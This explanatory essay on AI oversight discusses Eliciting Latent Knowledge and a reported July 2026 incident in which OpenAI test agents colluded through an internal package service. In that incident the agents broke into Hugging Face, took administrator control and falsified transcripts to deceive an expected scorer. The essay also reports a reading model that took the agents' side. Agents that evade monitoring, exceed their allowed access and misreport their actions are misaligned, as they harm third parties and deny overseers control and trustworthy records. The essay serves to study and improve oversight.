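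She might try asking the agents what they know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why training a model to answer such questions correctly might not make it answer honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look normal. But to predict that video, the AI may have to represent the theft internally.

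The AI's developers want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second component, the reporter. It receives the AI's internal state and answers questions in plain language. For training, people supply the answers in cases where they can judge what happened. At least two kinds of reporter could result:

- A direct translator finds the answer in the AI's internal state and puts it into words.
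- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | The diamond is there | It is gone | It is there |

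Let *z* be the AI's internal state and *x* be what the person sees. If *C* is the set of cases that people can judge correctly, then

*T*(*z*) = *H*(*x*) for every case in *C*

where *T* is the translator's answer and *H* is the simulator's. Both reporters get full marks on *C*, so no amount of training on those cases favours the honest one. The third row of the table separates them, but people would label that case wrongly. If it slipped into the training data, the honest reporter would lose marks for it.

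The argument also applies to a log. A model could fill in the engineer's "reason" field with its actual grounds or with whatever would satisfy her. If she added fields for risks, alternatives and confidence, both kinds of model could still give the same answers. This goes further than the finding that stated reasons are sometimes unfaithful, because these reasons would pass every test she could run.

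One reply is to give the overseer more cameras, more time or help from other AI systems. People could then judge more cases correctly, leaving fewer in which the two reporters differ. Christiano and his co-authors object that a capable enough AI may know things that people can't verify even with help. That objection is serious for an AI that develops new science, but weaker for billing, where almost every fact that matters can be checked with some effort. The engineer therefore has more to gain from better checks than from worrying about the cases that would remain.

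Another reply is that honesty may be easier to learn. Simulating a person's beliefs sounds like more work than reading off an answer, so developers could penalise reporters that are complicated or slow. But the AI may represent the world in terms so different from ours that translating them into ordinary language would be harder than predicting what a person would think. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. Their argument therefore shows that correct answers in training can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a dishonest one.

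There is some encouraging evidence that models can still represent much of the truth internally while giving wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on the models' activations from prompts without "Bob", which the models answered truthfully, and applied the probes to prompts with "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

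The engineer can't yet rely on this. Mallen and colleagues built the dishonesty into their models and knew when it would appear. Their probes also learned from correct labels. A probe trained on cases that people can judge faces the same problem as the reporter, because it might pick out what people would believe instead of what is true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that methods that need no labels can also find something other than the truth, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt, if it is a prominent feature. Most customers also can't see a commercial model's activations.

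### What the records of the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string to prove it succeeded. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, each supposedly isolated from the others.

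Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for downloading software packages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Nobody had intended this service for communication, so anyone listing the channels to log would probably have left it out. The agents also passed some files through outside services. A better specification could add these channels, but only after somebody had discovered them. An overseer therefore also needs to monitor the network and the shared services for unusual traffic, whatever its purpose.

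The investigators could still establish from the surviving records when the agents found each other, which agents coordinated the work, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the period they studied.

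The investigators could also reconstruct a probable motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out another way to generate the hidden string but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained that way. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

OpenAI gives a different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The actions alone fit both accounts, because an agent would download the same private data for either purpose. Wijk and colleagues' account better explains why agents that already had the string kept going, but it depends on messages and reasoning that the agents wrote. The investigators couldn't test it by rerunning the main model under different conditions, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident.

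OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer checking how an agent obtained the string, so the agents could have passed by submitting it. Because they believed somebody would judge their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them instead. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the record didn't match what the machine had done. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This conflicts with the finding of falsified transcripts unless the two refer to different logs.

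The agents made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. That made the chains of thought the most informative part of the record. In March, Kaptein and colleagues had written that their framework assumes agents don't plan around the rules that govern them, and had called this assumption reasonable for current agents. By July the assumption was no longer reasonable, at least for agents that ran this long on tasks they couldn't complete.

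Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

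### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. The dates in the table come from its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message for other agents on the package service | None reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None reported |
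| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the route they had used |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents set up a new message board | None reported |
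| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert, and OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | OpenAI stopped the tests |

Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the end of the tests. In June, responders knew that the agents were using the package service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't realize that the board existed or why it mattered when they dealt with the failure in early July. The repair closed one route, and the agents found another within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

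Both security alerts came from tools that monitored the infrastructure, even though the agents' reasoning was far more explicit. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research work such as these tests. The existing transcripts were good enough in July, but someone with the authority to stop the agents needed to be reading them.

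The tests also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The transcripts accurately recorded agents failing at these tasks, but people had to examine the tasks to find out whether they could be solved. Before a test begins, an overseer could remove tasks that nobody can show to be solvable, or arrange to give agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

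OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would probably have been fast enough, because the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrative access across several groups of machines.

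The claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but it was made with hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitor raises, and staff who receive many may respond as the on-call staff did in June. Davies and Bearman add that the safeguard works only while the chain of thought remains monitorable, and OpenAI's tests have since found that monitorability has declined in GPT-6 Astra.

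Better instructions would have reduced the risk too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when it gave them the instructions and harness from its products. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for the rest.

The engineer has one agent and far fewer transcripts, but she could easily make the same mistake of reading the record too late. She can decide beforehand which events should stop the agent, such as sending data to a new destination or changing its own permissions, and have the harness pause it when one occurs. The pause should last until she responds, because an alert alone won't stop the agent while she is asleep. Kaptein and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent should have to wait if the checking software itself fails.
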